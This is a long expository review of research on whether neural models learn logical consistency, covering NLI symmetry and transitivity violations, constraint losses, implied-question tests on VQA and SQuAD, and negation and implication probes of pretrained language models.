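The layer applies this derived rule first. If the generator produces 14 for the lowest level, 12 for the highest and 13 for the average, the layer keeps 14, raises the highest to 14 and then sets the average to 14. If it started with the highest level instead, all three values would become 12. Both records obey the rules, so the rules alone cannot determine which is more realistic. Stoian and Giunchiglia tried three ways of ordering the variables and kept the one that gave the most useful records.

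The layer reduced every violation rate to zero. It also made the records more useful, measured by the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), in 19 of 20 comparisons. The largest gain was for GOGGLE on the cervical cancer data, where the score rose from 0.04 to 0.25.

Most of the benefit comes from training the generator with the layer in place, so that it learns from the corrected outputs. Stoian and colleagues compared this with adding the layer to a finished generator. For WGAN, the average F1 score was 0.463 without the layer, 0.462 when they added it after training and 0.483 when they trained with it. For GOGGLE, the three scores were 0.344, 0.348 and 0.409. Both approaches removed all the violations, so the higher scores from training with the layer suggest that the generator learned something from the rules that it had not learned from the examples.

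A simpler remedy is to discard every generated record that breaks a rule and generate more. Stoian and Giunchiglia found that this lowered the F1 score in 17 of 20 comparisons. On the house price data, where every generated record broke a rule, this method produced no usable records in 24 hours.

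## Whether more labelled sentences make a classifier consistent

Annotators in natural language inference rarely label the same pair of sentences in both orders, so a classifier has to generalise from other pairs to learn that contradiction is symmetric. If it can, more labelled pairs should make it more consistent.

Most classifiers learn from two datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs, each beginning with a photo caption. Crowd workers saw the caption but not the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI adds about 393,000 pairs from other kinds of text. The main studies of consistency on these datasets tested models from 2018 and 2019, so their violation rates are out of date, but researchers have since repeated some of the tests.

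### Reversing a contradiction

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, wrote down five rules:

1. Every sentence entails itself.
2. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A.
3. If A entails B, then B does not contradict A.
4. If A is neutral towards B, then B does not contradict A.
5. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

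Rules 3 and 4 add little to rule 2. Together they mean that if A does not contradict B, then B does not contradict A, which is the same symmetry as in rule 2.

Minervini and Riedel trained three networks on SNLI and counted how often each broke the first four rules on the SNLI training sentences. The last two columns of the table give global and conditional violation rates for symmetry, calculated from their counts for rules 2 to 4. ESIM classified 201,622 of the 549,367 pairs as contradictions in at least one order, and 41,190 of those in only one order.

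| Network | Accuracy on SNLI test | Sentences that fail to entail themselves | Contradictions lost on reversal | Global symmetry rate | Conditional symmetry rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 81% | 23.76% | 46.17% | 25% | 60% |
| DAM | 86% | 0.09% | 16.70% | 13% | 33% |
| ESIM | 87% | 1.00% | 9.84% | 7% | 20% |

DAM and ESIM match the words of one sentence with similar words in the other before comparing them, so identical sentences are probably easy for them. Language models rarely fail this test. *Math Natural Language Inference* found 3 failures in 2,312 mathematical sentences. In one failure, the model's explanation described the two sentences as identical, but its answer was that neither entailed the other.

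The more accurate networks broke symmetry less often, as expected if violations are ordinary errors. But the comparison covers only three networks, and all of them had trained on these pairs in one of the two orders.

Minervini and Riedel also searched for new sentences that broke the rules. They started from sentences in the dataset, changed a word or added or removed a phrase, and discarded any result to which a language model gave a low probability. From the rest, they picked the version that most increased the inconsistency loss, which is the probability of the rule's "if" part minus that of its "then" part (or zero if the difference is negative). In one case, they replaced "school" with "dog" in a sentence about a school hosting an event. DAM then predicted that a longer sentence about the event contradicted the new one, but not that the new one contradicted the longer one, and the loss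 rose from 0.01 to 0.63. This kind of search can find violations but can't measure how common they are, and some of its sentences are strange ("A male man is getting a drink of water"). The percentages in the table come from simple counts, not from the search.

They then trained the networks further, adding the inconsistency loss on sentences found by the search. Violations fell sharply, while accuracy on SNLI rose by at most 0.3 points. DAM's accuracy rose from 47% to 83% on a difficult test made of the 100 pairs on which it was most inconsistent, with each pair included in both orders.

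A separate test suggests that this retraining had a side effect. Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, reversed the pairs in the SNLI test set. Entailment is not symmetric, so a good classifier should usually stop answering "entailment" when a pair is reversed. The network trained with Minervini and Riedel's method still gave that answer for 86% of the reversed entailments, compared with 32% for ESIM. None of the five rules forbids treating entailment as symmetric, so the network could make this mistake without being penalized. Wang, Sun and Xing do not establish the cause and call for further investigation.

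A classifier that labels two sentences a contradiction should give the same label when their order is reversed. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran the same test on classifiers built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They replaced 75,000 of the SNLI training pairs with pairs written by a language model, using DeepSeek-R1 for one classifier and Llama 3.3 for the other. The table shows how many contradictions in the SNLI test set each classifier recognised.

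| Classifier | Original order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Minervini and Riedel's method | 75.1% | 64.6% |
| ESIM | 86.1% | 70.1% |
| KIM (ESIM plus a database of word relations) | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| RoBERTa, with pairs from DeepSeek-R1 | 93.4% | 76.2% |
| RoBERTa, with pairs from Llama 3.3 | 93.6% | 83.7% |

The RoBERTa classifiers are more accurate than ESIM in both orders, but the one trained with DeepSeek-R1's pairs loses as many points as ESIM when the order is reversed. KIM loses far fewer, perhaps because a list of antonyms works equally well in both directions. The two RoBERTa classifiers had the same number of training pairs and almost the same accuracy in the original order, yet they differ by 7.5 points in reverse. Part of that gap may be due to chance, but it suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as their number.

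Larger language models still have this problem. *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (2023) found that ChatGPT, like the models tested on mathematical sentences, broke rules such as symmetry.

### Why the order matters

One cause of inconsistency is the way people wrote the sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that the second sentence in a pair is often enough to predict the label. For example, negation suggests "contradiction", and a phrase that states a purpose suggests "neutral". A classifier that relies on such cues loses them when the two sentences are swapped.

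Another cause is that reversing the sentences can change their meaning. If "A man is on a ladder" comes first, "The man is asleep" seems to be about the same man. In the reverse order, "a man" could introduce someone else, so "neutral" becomes a reasonable answer. Blanck and colleagues read 50 contradictions that their DeepSeek-R1 classifier recognised in both orders and 50 that became "neutral" on reversal. They found this pattern of "the" before "a" in 8 of the first group and 25 of the second. Weighting the samples by the size of each group gives an estimate that reversal changed the verdict for about 44% of contradictions with the pattern and 13% of those without it. The samples are small, but they suggest that a substantial share of the violations come from the test itself and that many others are real. According to Kalouli (2020), in *NLI Data and Annotation*, uncertainty about whether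 two sentences refer to the same person or thing also causes annotation problems in SNLI and MultiNLI.

Blanck and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the label "contradiction" may not be symmetric. Every SNLI caption describes a real photo, so "A contradicts B" could mean that A is possible and that B cannot be true alongside it. On this reading, the reversed pair can be a contradiction or neutral, but never an entailment. When the DeepSeek-R1 classifier had correctly recognised a contradiction, its label for the reversed pair satisfied this weaker rule in 99.6% of cases and full symmetry in 79.5%. They take the difference as evidence for the new reading, but a rule that allows two of the three labels is easier to satisfy than one that allows only one. Even on this reading, symmetry fails only when B is impossible in itself. Few crowd workers would have written impossible sentences,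 so the reading can explain very few of the violations.

### A hundred times as many labels

Li and colleagues directly tested the effect of more labels by training BERT on 1%, 5%, 20% and 100% of the labelled pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI combined. They then gave it both orders of 100,000 unlabelled pairs of image captions, sampled at random from the same topic. The table shows the verdicts of one model trained on all the data.

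| Original order | Reversed: entailment | Reversed: contradiction | Reversed: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4,649 | 1,491 | 14,708 |
| Contradiction | 1,508 | 10,712 | 6,459 |
| Neutral | 14,609 | 6,633 | 39,231 |

A pair breaks the symmetry rule if exactly one of its two verdicts is "contradiction":

- Broken pairs = 1,491 + 1,508 + 6,459 + 6,633 = 16,091, so the global violation rate is 16%.
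- Pairs with at least one verdict of contradiction = 16,091 + 10,712 = 26,803, so the conditional violation rate is 16,091 ÷ 26,803 = 60%.

Li and colleagues describe the second figure as a 60% chance that BERT will give an inconsistent verdict on the reversed pair after calling a pair a contradiction. That chance is actually 43%, since BERT called 18,679 pairs contradictions in the original order and changed its verdict on 7,967 of them when they were reversed. The 60% is the share of inconsistent pairs among those BERT called a contradiction in at least one order. It is higher because it counts each consistent pair only once, even though BERT called that pair a contradiction in both orders.

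The next table shows how the rates changed with the number of labels. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The limit is k × e, which here is twice the error rate on SNLI.

| Labels used | Accuracy on SNLI | Limit on global symmetry rate | Global symmetry rate | Conditional symmetry rate | Conditional transitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 40.6% | 38.6% | 71.7% | 13.4% |
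| 5% | 84.6% | 30.8% | 25.3% | 62.4% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 87.8% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 64.3% | 14.4% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 19.8% | 18.1% | 59.6% | 14.8% |

Training on all of the labels instead of 5% cut the global symmetry rate by more than a quarter, but the conditional symmetry rate barely changed and the conditional transitivity rate did not change. Dividing the global symmetry rate by the conditional one gives the share of pairs that BERT classified as a contradiction in at least one order. That share fell from about 41% to 30%, so most of the improvement came from predicting fewer contradictions, not from predicting them more consistently.

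Using a stronger model did not help either. An LSTM, which is an older type of network than BERT, had slightly lower symmetry violation rates when trained on all the labels: 16.8% globally and 53.6% conditionally.

These results favour the view that training on examples does not enforce logical rules. Training BERT on twenty times as many labels made it more accurate, but did not make its contradiction predictions much more symmetric. The results do not refute the view that violations are ordinary errors, because the global violation rate stayed below the limit in every row.

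### How the captions affect the result

The global rate of 18.1% is suspiciously close to the limit. For an error rate of 9.9% to produce it, almost every error would have to create or remove a contradiction, and BERT could almost never be wrong on both orders of a pair. More likely, BERT made many more errors on the caption pairs than on SNLI.

In SNLI, workers wrote each second sentence to fit the first, and each label applies to a third of the pairs. Two captions drawn at random are more likely to be unrelated. BERT still labelled 21% of the random pairs as entailments and 19% as contradictions, probably because it had learned from SNLI's even split. If many of those labels were wrong, the conditional rate mostly measures how consistent BERT is on pairs it has misclassified.

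Blanck and colleagues' results for transitivity support this explanation. They built chains of sentences by asking a language model to write a sentence that followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards an SNLI sentence. They counted only chains whose first two links the classifier had labelled correctly. The table compares their violation rates for the DeepSeek-R1 classifier with the conditional rates of one of Li and colleagues' BERT models.

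| Rule for sentences P, H and Z | BERT, random captions | RoBERTa, related sentences |
|---|---|---|
| P entails H, H entails Z: P entails Z | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| P entails H, H contradicts Z: P contradicts Z | 49.6% | 1.7% |
| P neutral to H, H entails Z: P does not contradict Z | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| P neutral to H, H contradicts Z: P does not entail Z | 9.3% | 0.3% |

The fall from 49.6% to 1.7% probably comes mainly from the difference in sentences. When a worker or a language model writes Z to contradict H, the conflict tends to be obvious, and it usually remains obvious beside P. RoBERTa is a better model than BERT, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Counting only correct starting labels does not explain it either, because the 1.7% rises to just 3.7% when all the chains are included. A low rate on chains written this way is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned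 transitivity, and a high rate on random captions is also weak evidence that it can't.

### Adding the rules to the training

Li and colleagues then trained the models again with constraint losses derived from their rules. They applied the symmetry loss to the training pairs in reverse and to 100,000 new pairs of captions, and the transitivity loss to 100,000 triples of captions. For a fair comparison, the model in the first row of the table also had a second round of training, but without the new losses.

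| Labels used | Added losses | Accuracy on SNLI | Global symmetry rate | Conditional symmetry rate | Pairs called a contradiction in at least one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 90.3% | 19.3% | 59.7% | 32% |
| 100% | Symmetry, on reversed training pairs | 90.3% | 6.2% | 28.1% | 22% |
| 100% | Symmetry, on captions as well | 90.5% | 1.4% | 26.8% | 5% |
| 100% | Symmetry and transitivity | 90.2% | 1.1% | 25.5% | 4% |
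| 1% | Symmetry, on reversed training pairs | 80.1% | 7.5% | 39.2% | 19% |
| 1% | Symmetry and transitivity | 80.6% | 7.8% | 34.0% | 23% |

A model trained with the constraint losses on 1% of the labelled pairs, about 9,400, was more symmetric than an ordinary model trained on all 940,000 in one order. Training on the 9,400 pairs and their reversals was enough to achieve this, although the resulting model was about ten points less accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that models do not learn consistency from labels because labels do not explicitly encode it.

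The second row is the best evidence that the effect of the loss generalizes. That model was trained without caption pairs, yet its conditional rate on captions was less than half that of the ordinary model. Adding captions to the training cut the global rate from 6.2% to 1.4%, but the conditional rate fell by only about one point. Almost all of the drop in the global rate came from the model predicting fewer contradictions.

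Counts for one fully trained model confirm the shift. In the original order, it called 83,670 of the 100,000 pairs neutral, up from 60,473, and 4,685 contradictions, down from 18,679. The number of pairs that broke the symmetry rule fell from 16,091 to 1,302. But the model called only 5,327 pairs contradictions in at least one order, so the conditional rate was still 24%.

The same happened with the rule that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. Its global violation rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, while the conditional rate fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. The global rate fell mostly because the retrained model's predictions met the "if" part of the rule in only about 0.4% of triples, compared with 3.6% before. The model improved more on the rules with a neutral first pair. For the rule that ends in "P does not contradict Z", the conditional rate fell from 9.0% to 1.8%.

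Calling more pairs neutral may well be correct, since most random captions are probably unrelated. The captions have no labels, so nobody can tell how many of the new answers are right. Accuracy on SNLI did not fall, but Li and colleagues point out that the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets together contain only about 7,000 neutral pairs, too few to represent all the ways sentences can be unrelated.

### Answers that follow from other answers

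A correct answer to one question often determines the answer to another. If a rose is red, the answer to "Is the rose red?" must be yes. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, wrote a program that turns a question and its answer into a new question of this kind. They applied it to VQA, a set of questions about images, and SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers the model must copy from a paragraph. They tested each model only on questions that followed from its own correct answers, so a wrong answer to the new question conflicted with its earlier one.

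One model correctly answered that an image contained one bird. It then denied that there was one bird, answered that there were two, and denied that there were any. The table shows how often three image models gave the implied answer.

| Model | Accuracy on VQA | Same fact ("Is this a bathroom?") | Necessary condition ("Are there any birds?") | Excluded alternative ("Is this a kitchen?") | Average |
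|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 61.5% | 76.6% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 72.7% |
| Count | 65.2% | 81.2% | 92.0% | 42.8% | 75.0% |
| BAN | 64.5% | 73.1% | 87.3% | 50.4% | 72.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% in each category, so two of the models did worse than chance on excluded alternatives. A tendency to say "yes" could explain part of this pattern. In Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, the implied answer is "yes" in the first two categories and "no" in the third. "Yes" is also usually the right answer in the original dataset, where it is correct for 87% of the questions that begin "Do you see a".

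The models did even worse when the program added one to a correct count and asked, for instance, whether an image with one bird contained two. The Count model, which has a component designed for counting, gave the implied "no" only 22.4% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the models had little practice in checking numbers, because numbers appear in 12.3% of the answers in the training data but only 0.3% of the questions. The transformer that could not negate an OR failed for a similar reason, as its training data contained no negated ORs.

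Ribeiro and colleagues tested four models on SQuAD with accuracy scores between 78 and 82. The models gave the answer implied by an earlier one 71% to 73% of the time, even though any overlap with the right words counted as correct. One model answered correctly that a prince named Zhenjin died in 1285, but when asked who died in 1285, it named Zhenjin's father, Kublai.

The test itself probably caused few of these violations. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 implied questions from each dataset, with the original question and answer but without the image or paragraph. The workers answered 99% of the VQA questions and 95% of the SQuAD questions, and 97% of their answers matched the implied ones. They could answer few of the control questions, which were about the same image or paragraph but did not follow from the original answer.

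Ribeiro and colleagues then added program-generated implied questions to the training data, with their answers as labels. Accuracy on the original questions changed by at most 1.5 points. The image models' consistency rose from 72–75% to 94–95% on new questions from the same program, but by only 3 to 6 points, to 76–78%, on implied questions written by people. The SQuAD models gained 7 to 10 points on the program's questions, but on people's questions one did not improve and the others gained 2 to 5 points. People had used forms that the program never produced, including comparisons, numbers written as words, and negations, on which all the models were very inconsistent. More labelled examples therefore made these models more consistent, but mainly on the kinds of implication that the new examples contained.

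## Whether predicting text teaches how statements bear on each other

Ordinary text contains indirect evidence about which statements fit together, although the training loss has no term that relates one statement to another. Researchers test how much a pretrained language model learns from this evidence by giving it related sentences with a word missing and comparing its predictions.

### The early probes

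In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested five models, including two sizes of BERT, on 42,867 sentences such as "Birds can ___" and their negations. BERT-large's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", with a higher probability for the negated sentence. In the largest group, about 20,000 sentences such as "Lexus is owned by ___", BERT-large's first choice was the same with and without the negation 45% of the time, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, an older model.

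A model has to fill the gap in this test, so it cannot answer that it doesn't know. A low overlap also doesn't prove that a model understands "not". For birth dates, BERT-large repeated its first choice only 0.3% of the time, but the models' predictions for the negated sentences were often nonsense.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that the models had seen too few negated sentences. They trained a new BERT on invented text with equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad". The text contained both kinds of sentence for 70% of the subjects and only one kind for the rest, and they tested BERT on the missing sentences. BERT completed 90% of the training sentences correctly but only 20% of the missing ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every test sentence correctly. Classification is easier, since it has only two possible answers, but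 the contrast suggests that BERT learned something from the labels that it had not learned from the text alone.

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) extended this approach to six rules. For each rule, they wrote an artificial text and trained BERT on it from scratch. Each text included the premises of every test fact but not the fact itself. The names were meaningless strings, so the examples in the table only illustrate the rules.

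| Rule | Example | Missing facts predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Birds can fly; birds are able to fly | 98% |
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle; Michelle married Barack | 98% |
| Inverse relations | John loves soccer; soccer thrills John | 87% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 81% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big; Jupiter is not small | 21% |
| Composition | Tigers are faster than sheep and sheep than snails, so tigers are faster than snails | 0.01% |

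Some of the high scores are misleading, because BERT had learned to treat every relation as symmetric, including the half that the researchers had filled with random facts. When they added relations that were never symmetric, BERT recognised only 15% of the new test cases as not symmetric. But BERT did learn two rules on which it had scored low after the researchers changed the text. It learned negation when they reduced the number of adjectives from 1,000 to 125, and composition when the text included more information about the things it described. Predicting text can therefore teach a model a rule, but the rule may be too broad, and what the model learns depends heavily on the text.

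Paraphrases are a simpler case, because they should always receive the same answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". Annotators accepted 95.5% of the 156 paraphrases they checked. Elazar and colleagues measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer, restricting each model to a list of suitable words. The best model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both patterns in 61.1% of pairs. Its consistency was 92% for capital cities but 44% for owners of companies and products. A baseline that always gave the most common answer was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

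The larger version of each model was two to four percentage points more consistent than the smaller one. The effect of more training text was less regular. Elazar and colleagues compared four RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Accuracy rose at every step, from 11% to 38%, while consistency fell from 37% to 30%, then rose to 32% and 51%. The first model was also smaller than the others, so the initial fall may not be due to the amount of text. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) fine-tuned models from the same series on a reasoning task and found that more pretraining text steadily improved both accuracy and consistency.

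### Many facts about one thing

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the model Macaw gave consistent answers about a single animal or plant. The test used 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, along with 2,612 rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". When Macaw accepted the "if" part of a rule, its answers broke the rule 27.5% of the time. Macaw's developers had tuned it on about 400,000 questions and answers, so the result doesn't show what text prediction alone teaches.

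Most of Macaw's mistakes were false "yes" answers, such as accepting that a poodle is a bathroom. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. A model that answered "yes" to everything would satisfy all the implications and break all the exclusions, which make up 30% of the rules. The 27.5% figure may therefore come more from a tendency to answer "yes" than from a failure to connect particular facts.

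The researchers then stored Macaw's answers and used a conventional program to revise them. The program penalized each changed answer according to Macaw's confidence in it, and also penalized each broken rule. It searched for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. For instance, Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have clashed with its answer that a pine is a tree, so the program rejected "vertebrate".

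This raised consistency to about 95% and the F1 score from 69 to 86. But the program could also introduce errors, and it once changed a correct answer to "a rat is a cat" because rats have tails and catch mice.

Macaw improved even without the program when the researchers added its own related answers to the question. It answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the question began with its earlier answer that swallows are not fish. Adding answers chosen for their relevance raised the F1 score to 79.5. Macaw could evidently use a related statement to answer a question when the statement was included, but often failed to use the same information when it was left out.

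### Entailment in the probabilities of sentences

Another approach measures the probability a model gives to a whole sentence after another sentence. Merrill and colleagues tested a theory that assumes writers avoid repeating themselves, so a sentence that already follows from the text (an entailed sentence) should be unlikely to come next. Entailed sentences were instead mostly more probable than others. The probabilities could still be used to tell entailed sentences from others better than chance, and on ordinary sentence pairs this generally worked better with models that predicted text more accurately. Copies of Pythia-12B saved during training showed that the ability rose sharply at around 1 billion tokens.

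Real writers repeat themselves fairly often. In samples from six sources, including books, news and reviews, between 0.24% and 1.9% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. Merrill and colleagues estimate that writers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000 sentences.

Part of the link between entailment and probability may have little to do with logic, since an entailed sentence often shares words and a topic with the sentence before it. Even if the link were perfect, a model's answers could still break logical rules.

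### From token probabilities to truth probabilities

In their formal analysis, Richardson and colleagues treat ordinary training as satisfying one long conjunction of statements about tokens. They also measured how well trained models satisfy other formulas. Their September 2026 study covers 12 pretrained models from Google's Gemma-3, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They turned each fact they took from two databases into a sentence with its last word missing, such as "A golden retriever is a ___".

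The probability of "dog" as the next token is not the probability that the statement is true, because acceptable words compete with one another. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC", which take probability from each other although they can mean the same thing. Richardson and colleagues correct for this competition in four steps:

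1. Rank the possible next tokens and keep the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%.
2. Calculate the entropy H of this group, which is higher when more tokens have a substantial share of the probability. The number e^H estimates how many serious alternatives there are.
3. Convert the token's probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply the odds by e^H.
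4. Convert the new odds back into a probability.

If p is 0.02 and H is 4, the odds are 0.0204 and there are about 55 serious alternatives. The new odds are 0.0204 × 54.6 = 1.11, or a probability of 0.53. In general, a word with an equal share among the serious alternatives ends up close to 0.5.

The reported 0.58 for "a computer is not an airplane" doesn't match this formula, which gives 0.23. The intended contrast still holds, because "a computer is an airplane" gets only about 0.002.

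### Scoring a rule against chance

Richardson and colleagues then combine the rescaled probabilities as Xu and colleagues' constraint loss does, by adding up the probability of every combination that the rule allows. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to the premise of an implication and 0.5 to its conclusion. The only forbidden combination is a true premise with a false conclusion, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the score is 0.6. This is below 0.75, the score that coin tosses would get.

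In the table, a, b and c are the rescaled probabilities of the statements in the order in which they appear.

| Rule | Example | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | A golden retriever is a dog, so it is a mammal | 1 − a(1 − b) | 0.75 |
| Transitivity | A golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal | 1 − ab(1 − c) | 0.875 |
| Negation | Exactly one holds: a golden retriever is a dog; a golden retriever is not a dog | a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) | 0.5 |
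| Category exclusion | Exactly one holds: a golden retriever is a mammal; a golden retriever is a reptile | a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) | 0.5 |
| Place exclusion | Exactly one holds: Paris is in Germany; Paris is in France | a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) | 0.5 |

The main result for each model is the share of examples that score above chance. Richardson and colleagues used an OpenAI model to remove ungrammatical, ambiguous, obscure or false examples. Two people then checked samples of 50 for each rule, and each approved at least 88% of the examples that the filter had kept. Between 307 and 975 examples remained for each rule and model family.

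### Larger models scored lower on two rules

The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Implication | Transitivity | Negation | Category exclusion | Place exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 79.7% | 81.0% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.2% | 40.4% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 52.7% | 23.1% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
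| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.8% | 76.4% | 17.2% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.1% | 56.4% | 20.9% | 65.9% | 12.6% |

All 12 models scored between 16% and 23% on negation, with no clear effect of size. On implication and transitivity, the largest model in each family did much worse than the smallest. Both results are surprising if violations are ordinary errors that shrink as models improve.

Richardson and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other ways of estimating the number of serious alternatives. Negation scores stayed below 21%, and larger models still did worse on implication and transitivity. But on category exclusion, the largest model in each family now did better than the smallest. Under one of these methods, the smallest Gemma-3 model scored 47.5% and the largest scored 72.0%.

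The results for place exclusion are much less stable. Gemma-3-12B scored 23.8% with the main method and 59.4% with one of the alternatives, so these figures reflect the rescaling more than what the model has learned about geography.

### What a low implication score means

On an implication, coherent probabilities never score below chance:

1. The conclusion holds whenever the premise does, so coherence requires b to be at least a.
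2. The score, 1 − a(1 − b), is therefore at least 1 − a(1 − a).
3. The product a(1 − a) is largest when a is 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so the score is at least 0.75.

Every score below chance therefore means the rescaled probabilities are incoherent. The test also misses some incoherent pairs, such as probabilities of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.8 for "mammal", which score 0.82. A stricter check counts how often the conclusion has a higher probability than the premise, which was true for 64.7% of examples with Gemma-3-270M but only 30.1% with Gemma-3-12B.

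Transitivity scores are harder to interpret because coherent probabilities can score below the chance level of 0.875. If two premises each have a probability of 0.7, they may both be true only 40% of the time, so the conclusion can coherently have a probability of 0.5, which gives a score of 1 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.755. A better check is whether the conclusion is more probable than the product of the premises' probabilities, which is the lowest coherent value if the premises are independent. Gemma-3-270M passed this check on 82.7% of examples and Gemma-3-12B on 42.3%, so the choice of chance level doesn't explain the decline.

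A greater difficulty is that the rescaled numbers may not measure what a model treats as true. Both parts of an implication complete the same words, as "dog" and "mammal" both complete "A golden retriever is a", so they compete for the same probability. Rescaling multiplies their odds by the same number, so it can never change which is more probable. A model that gives "dog" a higher probability because writers tend to use the more specific word will therefore look incoherent, even if it would answer "yes" when asked whether a golden retriever is a mammal.

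This is what happened with "Satsuma is a type of ___":

| Model | "mandarin" (premise) | "fruit" (conclusion) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The larger model seems to have learned more about satsumas. The smaller model passes mainly because it assigns the premise so little probability. It would have scored 0.97 even if it had assigned "fruit" a probability of 0. In the same way, a classifier can satisfy a rule about contradictions by rarely predicting one.

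The loophole is not the whole explanation. In the Llama-3 family, the average probability of the premise hardly changed with size (0.73 for the smallest model and 0.70 for the largest), but the average probability of the conclusion fell from 0.66 to 0.50. Competition between words could cause such a fall, and so could people's tendency to prefer words of medium generality. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a finding from 1970s psychology that people shown a picture of a dog will usually call it a "dog" rather than an "animal". A model that predicts human text more accurately may reproduce that preference. Richardson and colleagues don't test this explanation.

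A stricter version of the test requires the model to accept every true statement in the example, so a model gets no credit for doubting the premise. On this version, the share of implication examples above chance barely changed with model size in two families, rising from 39.5% to 40.7% in Gemma-3 and from 51.6% to 53.3% in Qwen3. In Llama-3 it still fell, from 60.8% to 43.9%. Most of the apparent decline in Gemma-3 and Qwen3 therefore came from giving small models credit for doubting the premise.

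Richardson and colleagues warn that the results do not show that larger models reason worse overall. Larger models may distribute probability differently among related words, which can lower their score on one rule while improving other abilities. The method also covers only single-token completions, and the database examples may contain errors that the filter missed. A direct question, such as "Is a satsuma a fruit?", would avoid the competition between "mandarin" and "fruit", but it would no longer test plain text prediction.

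### What a low negation score means

The negation test passes only if one probability is above 0.5 and the other is below it. Two very different failures can get the same score:

| Probability of the word without "not" | Probability of the word with "not" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

In the second row, the model accepts both a statement and its negation, which is a contradiction. In the third row, the word is an unlikely continuation of either sentence. Both numbers can be low because they measure whether the word is a plausible continuation. If they were probabilities of truth, they would have to add up to 1. Someone who writes "A satsuma is not a" could name any of thousands of things next, and someone who writes "A satsuma is a" will probably not choose "citrus". The published scores don't separate the two kinds of failure, so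 a negation score of 20% doesn't mean that a model contradicts itself on 80% of examples.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two fixed words. After "An animal that is an amphibian is a", a model should prefer "frog" to "mammal", and after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it should prefer "mammal". The researchers tested six open models on 648 such pairs of sentences. The models chose the right word for 92% to 97% of sentences without a negation but only 45% to 58% of those with one.

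These figures give a minimum for the share of pairs on which each model contradicts itself. Llama-3.1 was right on 95.2% of the plain sentences and 50.5% of the negated ones, so it must have preferred the same word in both sentences for at least 44.7% of the pairs (95.2 − 50.5). Across the six models, this minimum ranges from 36% to 51%. The weakness shown by the early result about birds that can and cannot fly is therefore not limited to BERT.

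Adding "not" did move the two scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs, but often not far enough to change which was higher. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier words. In the later layers, attention promoted words associated with the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian", whether or not the sentence contained a negation. When the researchers blocked attention in those layers, Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. They chose the layer that gave the best result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

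The researchers also examined copies of the model OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its training on text. Its accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply at first, then rose again and levelled off. The researchers suggest that the tendency to promote associated words forms early in this training. The model also responded to "not" from an early stage, so the same training appears to have produced both the correct response to negation and the tendency that often overrides it.

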